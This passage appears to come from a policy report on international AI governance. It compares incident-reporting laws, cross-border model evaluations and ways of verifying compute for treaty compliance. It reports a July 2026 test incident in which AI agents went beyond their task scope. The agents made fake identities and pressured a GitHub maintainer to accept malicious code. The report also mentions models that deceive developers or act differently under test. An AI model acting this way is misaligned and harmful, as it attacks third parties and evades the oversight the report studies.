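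A Californian official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Arnold and Llerena reached a similar view by comparing the attack with the law's four categories of incident. Three categories did not apply, since nobody had died or been injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The attack might have met some of these conditions, but the law requires all of them.

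*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable in the EU, and OpenAI did tell the AI Office. The paper warns that future incidents may not be reportable. One reason is that the duties begin only when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI had never released the model chiefly responsible, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out. The risk that most worries MIRI, a very capable model escaping from a laboratory before release, could also fall outside these duties.

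The EU act's wording is also unclear. It defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or serious harm to property, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) finds many of the terms vague or undefined. OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported. Regulators need some minimum severity, for the same reason the incident channel does. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, cites one account of tens of thousands of cases of similar misbehaviour at frontier companies.

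To see how the deadlines compare, suppose that a company large enough for every law learns at 9:00 on Monday 1 March 2027 that an agent built on its released model has escaped its control and broken into a hospital's network, and that a patient was injured as a result. The reports would fall due as follows:

- **China:** 13:00 the same day, if the company runs the affected network in mainland China and the damage is severe enough.
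- **California, urgent report:** 9:00 on Tuesday, if someone is still in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- **New York:** 9:00 on Thursday.
- **EU:** Saturday 6 March, the code's five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach. The limit would be two days if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.
- **California, ordinary report:** 16 March.

South Korea's act sets no deadline, and the accord does not require companies to tell the government. If the network were in China, Chinese officials could hear about an American company's failure before any American authority did. For the smaller company with the 3 × 10^25 model, New York and California would no longer be on the list.

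None of these reports goes automatically to the staff of the planned incident channel between Washington and Beijing. California's emergency office sends an annual summary to the governor and legislature, but the summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or national security, according to CounselStack's copy of the law.

The July attack changed OpenAI's position on SB 53. The company lobbied against the California law but later asked the state to strengthen it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

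### Why the rules stay different

Some of the differences follow from what each government wants. The EU treats a model much like other products in its single market, so it expects the producer to address risks before they cause harm. China uses its filing system mainly to control what the public reads. The US administration wants American technology to spread, and the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents the rejection of global governance as a path to "real AI sovereignty". A better threshold will not change the position of a government that rejects global rules on principle.

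Regulation also varies with legal tradition. The AI Office can impose a fine itself, while California's attorney general has to go to court. American law also relies more on disclosure. Once a company publishes a safety framework, California can sue it for breaking its own promises, even though the state never decided what the framework should contain. An EU official might consider this far too weak, while an American official might argue that the companies understand their models better than any regulator.

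Companies have reasons to limit what regulators learn from one another. A good evaluation reveals how a model works and where it fails, so a developer that trusts the EU's AI Office with the results may not want them passed to other governments. California lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, so a foreign regulator reading them may miss the most useful parts.

The national-security exemptions will probably be the hardest to change. The EU act and the Council of Europe's convention both leave out systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, and South Korea's act has a similar exemption. A government could run the same weights in a chatbot covered by the law and in a military planning system that is exempt.

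Ordinary politics explains some of the remaining differences. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 after eight of the state's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening, as Pho recounts. SB 53 had to be narrow for California to pass a law at all. But New York's move towards California's text shows that lawmakers will sometimes accept another jurisdiction's wording to spare companies a second set of rules.

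### Common technical standards

Governments with different aims can still use the same measurements. A law can state a goal and leave the method to a technical standard, which experts can revise without amending the law. Under the EU act, for example, a developer that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks, according to the bill text reproduced by the law firm Sidley. A good international standard could therefore influence practice in both places without a treaty.

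Governments can most easily standardise the things that reveal the least information, such as how to count training compute and what an incident report should contain. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had reporting mandates for general-purpose AI in July 2025, so many governments have yet to design a form and could adopt an existing one, such as the European Commission's template. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report does not count as admitting wrongdoing, a rule other countries would be wise to copy.

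A shared test for dangerous abilities would be much more useful but much harder to agree on. Standards bodies often take years to finish a standard, while models change within months. Many existing standards also cover how a company manages risk instead of what its model can do, so a company could meet them and still have a dangerous model.

### Accepting each other's evaluations

Under mutual recognition, one country accepts a test carried out in another instead of repeating it. California law has a limited version: the state's emergency office may designate a federal reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and developers can then follow the federal rule instead. No such federal rule exists yet, and the clause does not cover foreign laws.

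The EU's incident-reporting rules are stricter than California's in one respect and looser in another. The EU sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, while California allows 15 days. But the EU's definition of an incident requires actual harm, while the fourth category in California's definition covers dangerous deception that has not yet harmed anyone. Officials deciding which law is stricter would have to compare them clause by clause.

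Agreements to accept another country's safety checks can take two decades to carry out. The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to work towards accepting each other's inspections of drug factories. They began doing so only in 2017, and American officials did not finish assessing the inspectorates of all 28 member states until 2019. The two sides still recognise only the inspections, and each decides for itself which medicines to allow. A similar deal for AI would be politically easier than a shared licence, because a government could accept a foreign laboratory's finding and still make its own decision about the model.

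Mutual recognition of test results can also make regulators more likely to miss a danger. Suppose A's laboratory misses a dangerous ability 10% of the time and B's misses it 40% of the time. If both test the model and their errors are independent, they both miss it 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% of the time. If each jurisdiction accepts the other's result and the company can choose where to test, it may choose B, which raises the chance of a miss to 40%. The gap would be smaller in practice because laboratories that use similar methods make similar mistakes. But governments should probably keep some duplicate tests for the most serious risks and drop the rest to save companies time.

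None of this would help with the model trained on 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The United States would have no test of its own for the EU's result to replace, so recognising that result would mean creating a new duty, which is a political decision.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a way to pressure countries whose rules are too weak. An international organisation would set minimum standards for how states regulate civilian AI, audit each state, and certify those that meet the standards. Members would ban imports of goods that embody AI from uncertified jurisdictions and refuse to sell them inputs for AI, such as specialised chips. The organisation would not have to inspect every company or see any model's weights, because it would only judge whether each national regulator does its job.

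The United States would have trouble passing such an audit today. The accord has no enforcer and no penalties, and Congress could override the state laws. The EU's rules for frontier models are binding, but other parts of its system lag. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for market surveillance, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Auditors would need to look at staff and cases as well as legal texts.

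Trager and colleagues draw on civil aviation, where a similar system works fairly well. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how states supervise their airlines but cannot punish them, so other states impose penalties. After ICAO announced a significant safety concern about Thailand in 2015, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines. The United States did its own assessment and lowered Thailand's safety rating, which stopped Thai airlines from adding American routes. Thailand reformed its regulator, and ICAO withdrew the concern in 2017.

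Countries can enforce aviation rules because an aircraft has to land where officials can see it. Customs officers can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified AI model to design an imported pump. Restrictions on chips and on direct access to AI services would be easier to enforce than a ban on every product made with the help of AI.

Shipping is a less encouraging precedent. Owners can register a ship in almost any country, and some countries compete for registration fees by offering lax supervision. Ports responded by inspecting foreign ships themselves and detaining dangerous ones. The International Maritime Organization also publishes a list of states that properly train and certify seafarers, which is very close to what Trager and colleagues propose. The first list, in 2000, already included more than 70 countries. An organisation that depends on its members' goodwill may find it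 hard to fail them, and a country that wanted to attract AI companies could do only the minimum needed for a certificate.

Neither precedent shows how to exclude a state that everyone else depends on. Members that cut off the United States would lose access to Nvidia's chips and about three quarters of the computing power that the UN panel counted. This would hurt them more than it hurt the United States, and American officials would know it. China has less compute, but it has its own frontier models and already faces chip restrictions, so members would have less left to take away. The threat of exclusion is strongest against the countries that matter least, those that do not train frontier models.

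Smaller powers can sometimes act against a product when they cannot act against a country. For decades, most aviation authorities largely trusted American certification of Boeing aircraft. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the model the next day, the EU a day later, and the United States a day after that. China and the EU did not have to expel the United States from ICAO to do this. Since August, European regulators have similarly had the legal power to block a single American AI model while Europe trades normally with the United States. But the 737 MAX was grounded only after two crashes had killed 346 people, and a regulator that waits for similar evidence about an AI model may act too late.

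Jurisdictional certification would therefore work better after the United States and China had agreed on limits. Together, they could control enough chips and AI services to make certification worth having for everyone else. Each would still have to trust the other's evaluations, including those of models the other would rather not show.

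## Testing AI capabilities across borders

If a British laboratory finds that a model can plan a cyberattack, an official in another country might act on the finding without repeating the test. But the official would first need to know how the laboratory got its result, because two competent laboratories can test the same model for the same danger and get different results.

### From a danger to a decision

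A capability evaluation usually takes seven steps. Testers choose a danger, such as help with hacking, and build tasks that represent it. They give the model tools, for example a command line and a simulated network. They then try to draw out its best performance, which researchers call elicitation, by improving its instructions or allowing it more attempts. Next they score the results and compare the score with a threshold. Finally, someone decides what to do about the model. Two laboratories could differ at every step:

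| Step | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Finding flaws in one program | Taking over a whole network |
| Tasks | Public, so developers may have trained on them | Secret, so outsiders cannot check them |
| Tools | Command line | Command line and internet access |
| Elicitation | One attempt per task | Five attempts per task |
| Scoring | Another AI model grades the results | Human experts grade the results |
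| Threshold | Half of the tasks solved | One complete attack |
| Decision | Release with a warning | No release |

The number of attempts alone can reverse a result. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each task on any one attempt. A laboratory that allows one attempt will report a score of about 20%. A laboratory that allows five, and counts a task as solved if any of them works, will report

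1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

If the threshold were 50%, the model would fall below it in one country and above it in the other, even though neither laboratory had made a mistake. Five attempts are a better guide to what a hacker could do if they can easily keep trying, while one attempt is better if the first failure would raise an alarm.

A model's test score also depends on the software that testers build around it. In November 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard set-up. A standard set-up makes it easier to compare models fairly, but regulators who worry about misuse should probably care more about the higher score, since a determined user could adapt the set-up too. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

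### What the institutes learned by testing together

AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, have tried to find out how much these choices matter. In 2024 they formed what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

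The network has published three joint exercises, starting with a pilot in November 2024. For the second, in February 2025, Singapore's institute tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) reports that another AI model judged whether each answer was safe, and people at the institutes then judged the answers again. The AI judge and the human judges disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In the most common type of disagreement, the tested model gave a warning followed by harmful information, and the AI judge judged the answer safe.

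Differences in national law also complicated the human judges' work. Canada's institute assessed the Cantonese answers and found that some prompts meant to test for wrongdoing were harmless under Canadian law. One concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose Canadian copyright expired in 2016. Testers in a country where the copyright still applied could correctly have marked the same answer as a violation. Cybercrime and weapons laws probably differ less than copyright terms, but two laboratories would still need to agree on what counts as harmful help.

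The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which use tools and work through tasks in many steps. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. The UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, reports that two AI judges disagreed with human judges in about 23% and 28% of cases. The AI judges were too lenient in most languages. If an AI judge disagreed with people on 23% of tasks, and was too lenient each time, it would pass a model on 63% of tasks when people passed it on 40%.

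UK AISI led the other part, on hacking. Testers from Britain, Australia and the EU ran two open-source models on public tests and then varied the settings. When they raised the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, one model became less accurate while the other hardly changed. Laboratories that agreed on a single temperature could therefore still put one model at a disadvantage. Doubling the amount of text each model could process made almost no difference. The testers also found bugs in the simulated computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks that the models failed, so the bugs may have caused some of those failures.

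These exercises are useful evidence about testing methods, but much weaker evidence about whether governments would rely on each other's findings. The institutes kept individual models' results anonymous, and no government had to restrict a model because of its score.

The exercises also gave some members little opportunity to check the results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) categorises what each institute did in all three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but there is no record of it running a model. The same is true of Canada's institute, so national wealth does not fully explain the difference. A government in this position can help design a test and still have to rely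 on another country to report the score accurately. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

The United States did not take part in the third exercise, and Adan and colleagues found none after it. In 2026 the network instead completed its first guidance on good practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, make evaluations comparable, improve elicitation and keep logs. Alongside the guidance, Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive material, such as test data on biological weapons. A foreign government could then judge whether the method was sound, but not whether the withheld tasks were hard enough.

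### Three estimates for one Chinese model

The United States has meanwhile tested Chinese models on its own. In June 2025 it turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has since assessed models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. CAISI does not need these companies' permission, because they publish their models' weights.

DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how far evaluations can diverge. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own figures suggested about two. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) gives a third estimate:

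| Tester | What the estimate rests on | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| UK AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI | Benchmarks in five fields, some of them not public | About 8 months |

CAISI's figure comes from a method designed for marking exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

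chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 3^2.3, or about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks on which DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of success.

CAISI's overall score gives each field equal weight, which hides how much the gap between the models varies by field. On one mathematics test, DeepSeek V4 got 97% and GPT-5.5 got 100%. On a hacking test, the scores were 32% and 71%, respectively. A tester who cared mainly about mathematics would consider China and the United States nearly level.

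These differences would matter in an agreement. Suppose two governments allowed companies to publish the weights only of models at least six months behind the frontier. DeepSeek could publish V4 Pro under CAISI's estimate but not under UK AISI's, and DeepSeek's own favourable figures would count against publication. The size of the lead also affects how long a pause could last in Gan's model.

Laboratories that run the same test can reach different conclusions by chance. In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and that Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, a second laboratory that also made ten attempts would have a 35% chance (0.9^10) of seeing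 no successes, and might then report that Kimi K3 could not carry out the attack.

### Why a rival may not believe the result

CAISI took sensible precautions with DeepSeek V4. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, used the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to rule out errors. UK AISI took part in the Kimi K3 test, which provided a further check, although Britain is an American ally.

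A Chinese official would still have grounds for suspicion. CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, is now called CAISSI. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties, which include assessing "adversary" systems, opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and helping to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. Some of its tests are openly political. CAISI (2025) measured how closely another Moonshot model's answers matched the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. Such tests may be useful to buyers, but they make it easier for Beijing to dismiss the hacking scores as propaganda too.

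Almost any result would also help one side of an American policy debate. People who favour chip export controls can cite a long Chinese lag as evidence that the controls work, and people who want to ban Chinese models can cite a Chinese model's high score on a hacking test. The engineers who run the tests may be scrupulous, but a foreign government cannot easily verify that they are.

Suspicion reduces the value of a finding. Suppose officials in country B think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. Country A's laboratory detects the ability 70% of the time when it exists, and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when it does not. If A reports a danger, B should raise its estimate to

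(0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 78%

If B suspects that A exaggerates, and puts the false-alarm rate at 25%, the same report raises B's estimate only to 41%. B might restrict the model at 78% but insist on running its own test at 41%. A could overcome B's doubt by handing over a working attack that the model wrote, but that would give a rival a weapon.

American testers also have better access than Chinese ones. They can download and run Kimi K3, while the leading American models are closed. CAISI and UK AISI tested those American models with their safeguards switched off, which a Chinese laboratory could not do without the developers' help. The Chinese government would have little reason to accept an agreement in which Americans could test both countries' models thoroughly and Chinese officials could not.

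Chinese companies also assess their own models. In August 2026 Z.ai warned that its GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that to Wagner's knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before. The decision is a good sign, because Z.ai accepted a delay when it could have said nothing. But Z.ai was judging its own product, so a foreign government would have at least as much reason to doubt its findings as to doubt a CAISI report. The delay also gave only brief protection, because users who download a model's weights can remove many of its safeguards.

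### When a test escapes into the real world

A test can also cause an incident in another country. In July 2026, UK AISI was comparing two simulated networks by having AI agents attack them. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

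In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real software project on the code-sharing platform GitHub. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, who refused, to approve the change. The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, when UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic and stopped the runs within about an hour. They found no evidence of resulting harm.

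Mythos 5 went beyond the test in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%). That rate is a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere. Some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left on GitHub, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could succeed only by exceeding the scope of its task. UK AISI had also not specifically told the agents to avoid social engineering or limit how they used the internet, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions. In October, UK AISI published a study of why the model had attempted the attack.

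UK AISI, a British government body, had accidentally attacked users of GitHub, an American platform, with an American company's model. The two countries are allies, and UK AISI notified GitHub and published its findings. If a Chinese state laboratory had run the test, American officials would have seen fake identities, malicious code and disguised traffic from a rival government's computers, and could easily have mistaken the incident for a deliberate attack. The laws compared earlier mainly impose duties on companies, and neither Washington nor Beijing has said whether the planned incident channel would cover a government's own tests.

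A short rule could cover such tests. Laboratories would keep agents off the open internet unless they had a specific reason to allow access, monitor each run in real time, and promptly warn any country an agent reached. UK AISI is already making the first two changes, but warning other countries would depend on a working channel for reporting incidents. Other laboratories need similar rules. Anthropic identified four earlier incidents in which an outside partner's tests were mistakenly connected to the internet, although the partner had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access.

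### What rivals could safely share

Bessent's planned exchange of testing practices would require the United States and China to decide what they can show each other. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, offer four criteria for judging joint research. It could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a partner an opportunity to do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software. They apply these criteria to four areas:

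| Area | Main concerns | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Inspectors might learn about a rival's hardware, and a partner might plant a flaw that hides cheating | Lower |
| Protocols, such as a shared definition of an incident | States might steer standards to favour their own companies | Lower |
| Infrastructure, such as shared computers | A partner might use it to build dangerous systems | Higher |
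| Evaluations | Tests might expose secrets or help a rival improve its models | Higher |

Governments most need to compare tests of dangerous capabilities, but they also have the most reason to keep those tests secret. This is partly because elicitation methods, which testers use to draw out a model's abilities, also work outside the laboratory. Researchers found that models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step", and developers have since built that instruction into some products. If a tester found a similar trick for hacking tasks, sharing it would give a rival a better hacking tool. A government that wanted to build a dangerous model could also use the test tasks to measure its progress.

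Bucknall and colleagues based the ranking on their own judgement. They did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation or suggest that states avoid the harder areas. The risk also varies within each area. Rivals could share software for running tests, such as UK AISI's Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot, with little risk. They could also work together on tests for false or biased answers, or on making evaluations more reliable.

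As a first step, the United States and China could run the same harmless test on the same open-weight model and work out why their scores differed. Each side would learn how careful the other's testers were without seeing any dangerous tasks. This would justify only some extra trust, because a laboratory that did well might still be poor at testing for biological weapons, or lie about the results. The two countries could also exchange methods for containing AI agents during tests. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions, because it could explain them without revealing how its weapons worked. Methods for keeping an AI agent off the internet might be similarly safe to share.

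Bucknall and colleagues consider verification research more suitable for cooperation because it mostly confirms claims a country has already made. A method for checking how much compute a training run used, for example, would probably not help anyone build a better model. Governments would need verification even if they fully trusted each other's laboratories, since a test result has little use without proof that the tested model is the one the company runs.

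## Technical means of checking compliance

A government has to know where a rival's chips are and what they are doing before it can check which model the rival is running. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) split this into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a state's declared computing is what the state claims, and that the state has no undeclared large computing projects. The paper draws on a literature review and interviews with 18 experts, and covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months.

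The table compares the main methods, assuming that the inspected state cooperates where a method requires it:

| Method | What it can show | What a rival might learn | Main cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, power and supply records | Large sites and their rough size | Little | Analysts | Usable now |
| Declaring and counting chips | How many chips a state has, and where | Total computing capacity | Staff and record-keeping | Usable now |
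| Inspectors and cameras | Whether declared chips stay in place | The site's layout and security | Staff and travel | Usable almost at once |
| Re-running samples of work | Whether a computation was what the operator declared | Code, data and weights, unless the checks are sealed off | Extra secure computers | Pilots under way |
| Network taps | What enters and leaves a group of chips | Very little, if the taps are secure | Under 0.01% to about 1.5% of the data centre's cost | Pilots under way |
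| Security features in chips | Which code and model a chip is running | Potentially a lot, if the feature has a flaw | Possibly new chips | Basic versions exist, but rivals could not yet rely on them |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden projects and false records | Whatever staff reveal | Low | Usable now |

### Finding data centres and counting chips

The largest AI data centres hold more than 100,000 chips and use as much electricity as a medium-sized city, so a government would struggle to hide one from satellites. Smaller sites are harder to find. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) collected public data on more than 500 systems and estimated that these made up only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Intelligence agencies can supplement public data with secret sources, but they could miss sites too.

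*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, MIRI's 2024 survey of methods, recommends tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. One reason is that developers are getting better at spreading a training run over many small sites. Another is that very few firms make advanced chips, so their sales records are a good place to start.

Each state would declare what chips it has and where they are, and inspectors would compare the declaration with the manufacturers' records. Suppose the records show a million H100s delivered to a country that now declares 970,000, including broken ones. The gap of 30,000 chips could be a bookkeeping error, but that many chips, at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 96 days. A 3% error is therefore too large to ignore. Smuggling makes the records less reliable, because a chip's first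 buyer may resell it.

### Inspectors and cameras

Inspectors can count chips, look for tampering and install cameras to make sure none leave the building. They can do this with existing technology, but the host government must be willing to let them in, and getting that access was the difficulty with earlier treaties.

Visits would probably be infrequent. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or a little over two per facility. Inspectors who come every few months can confirm that the chips are still there, but not how they were used between visits.

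Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed 99 verification arrangements from 33 treaties. Two-party treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, while treaties among many countries used an institution's inspectors 47% of the time. Under a first agreement, the United States and China would therefore probably send their own inspectors to each other's sites.

For a wider treaty, they propose a new organisation with a Global AI Monitoring Network. The network would continuously collect power-grid data, chip export records, cloud computing usage patterns and any data that operators volunteer. These data would feed the automatic inspection triggers described earlier, and inspectors would also make routine visits to the most important sites. The idea draws on the 337 facilities that monitor the world for nuclear tests. But a forbidden training run may lack the clear physical signature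 of a nuclear explosion, because its power use may look the same as that of a heavily used chatbot. The network would probably be better at detecting odd changes at known sites than at finding hidden sites.

### An accounting check

An inspector can learn a lot from an electricity meter. Suppose a data centre draws 140 megawatts, and each installed H100 accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. If the chips achieve 40% of their maximum speed, then

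140,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW = 100,000 chips

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

A run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore use about 2.9 million chip-days, where a chip-day is one chip working for one day. Over a 90-day quarter the site has 9 million chip-days available, and the inspector can compare that with what the operator declares:

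| Entry | Chip-days |
|---|---|
| Answering customers' requests | 6.6 million |
| Permitted training runs | 1.2 million |
| Repairs and idle time | 0.8 million |
| Total declared | 8.6 million |
| Total available | 9.0 million |
| Unexplained | 0.4 million |

The unexplained chip time is enough for about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If the declared entries are true, the site would pass under a treaty with a limit of 10^26 FLOP. MIRI's draft treaty bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, so the same gap could hide more than a dozen forbidden runs. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes only 29,000 chip-days, or 0.3% of the quarter's total, so the operator would have to account for about 99.7% of its chips' time to rule one out.

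The chip count also depends on the estimate of 1.4 kilowatts per chip. If a more efficient site needed only 1.2 kilowatts per chip, the same meter reading would mean about 117,000 chips. The additional 17,000 could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in less than two days. Inspectors would therefore have to count the chips as well as read the meter. They would also need to know the type of chip, since newer chips generally do more calculations with the same electricity.

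Even an exact electricity reading would not show whether the declared entries are true, because chips use power both to train models and to run them for customers.

### Re-running a sample of the work

Inspectors can check the declared entries by picking some of the recorded computations at random and running them again. If the results match, the chips did what the operator said. The chance of catching at least one false record is

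1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the share of records that are false and n is the number of checks. This assumes that inspectors sample in proportion to chip time and that a check always exposes a false record.

In the example, a secret run of 10^26 FLOP would use 32% of the quarter, and eight checks would have a 95% chance of catching it. A secret run of 10^24 FLOP would need about 930 checks for the same chance. Cankaya (2026) points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that the number of checks depends on the share of false records, not the size of the data centre. But a treaty would limit the size of a training run, and the same run takes up a smaller share of a bigger site. At a data centre ten times as large, inspectors would need about 9,300 checks to catch the run of 10^24 FLOP.

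Repeating a computation exactly is hard because computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. Operators would have to record details such as how many requests the chips processed together.

The records would also contain customers' conversations and possibly the model's weights. Cankaya, who works at MIRI, designed a system that would keep this material from the inspecting state and could be added to existing data centres:

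1. Devices on the network cables, called taps, turn the traffic into hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change but does not reveal the data.
2. The inspecting state receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
3. The inspecting state later picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to provide the matching data in a sealed room at the site.
4. Three separate computers re-run the work. The operator trusts one, the inspecting state trusts another, and a third party trusts the last.
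5. If the computers agree, both sides receive a very short result, such as confirmation that there was no problem.

Neither country would have to trust the other's chips, but both would have to guard the site. Each would also have to make sure that the other's equipment was not secretly sending out information.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which let an operator prove mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the private data behind it, might eventually replace the sealed room. Such proofs are still slow. In one demonstration that Cankaya cites, a chip took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), a task that normally takes less than a second. Inspectors would need proofs for only a small sample of the work, however, which makes the delay less of a problem.

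### Measuring network traffic and power

Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that tapping a data centre's connections to the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre. Tapping the much heavier traffic between chips inside it would cost about 0.2–1.5%. For a $4 billion site, that is less than $400,000 for the external taps and about $8–60 million for the internal ones.

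States could also limit the traffic between chips instead of reading it. Chips that train a model together have to exchange updates to billions of weights, whereas chips that answer written questions mostly send out text. The MIRI survey describes a group of 128 chips with fast connections between them but a very slow connection to everything else. These chips could serve customers but would contribute little to a large training run, and inspectors would not need to see any code. The survey describes this as one of the most promising methods, although better techniques for distributed training could weaken it.

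*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes another way to use the taps. Inspectors would test how well a permitted computation predicts what leaves the chips. If it predicts almost everything, a cheater has very little room to send out the results of secret work.

Power sensors reveal less about a company's secrets than network traffic does. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested one by clamping a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recording 23.4 hours of current. A program learned what the current looks like when the chip is idle or answering requests, and raised an alarm when the current looked different. Without any examples of forbidden training, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8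 hours of permitted work.

These results are much better than one might have expected from MIRI's 2024 survey. In it, MIRI judged that power readings would probably not be enough to catch a determined state, but might work if inspectors could first record examples of permitted work. Kimpson's method relies on such recordings. Earlier programs that learned from examples of training correctly identified 97% or 98% of ordinary work, but in the worst case detected only 43% of training disguised in a way that was not in their examples.

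A single chip running a very small model is very different from a frontier data centre. If each of 100,000 chips raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 11,000 an hour. However, one alarm is too few to establish a rate. Inspectors could also ignore alarms that did not spread to other chips or last, because a large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for days. The method also depends on good recordings of permitted work. If these are incomplete or someone has tampered with them, the program can miss training without any sign of failure. Kimpson did not test the detector against an operator who adapts to it.

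### Security features in chips

Some modern chips can produce a signed statement of the code they are running and the model they have loaded. Baker and colleagues think features like these could eventually give the clearest view of how a state uses its chips. Chips could also report their approximate location, which would help inspectors track them.

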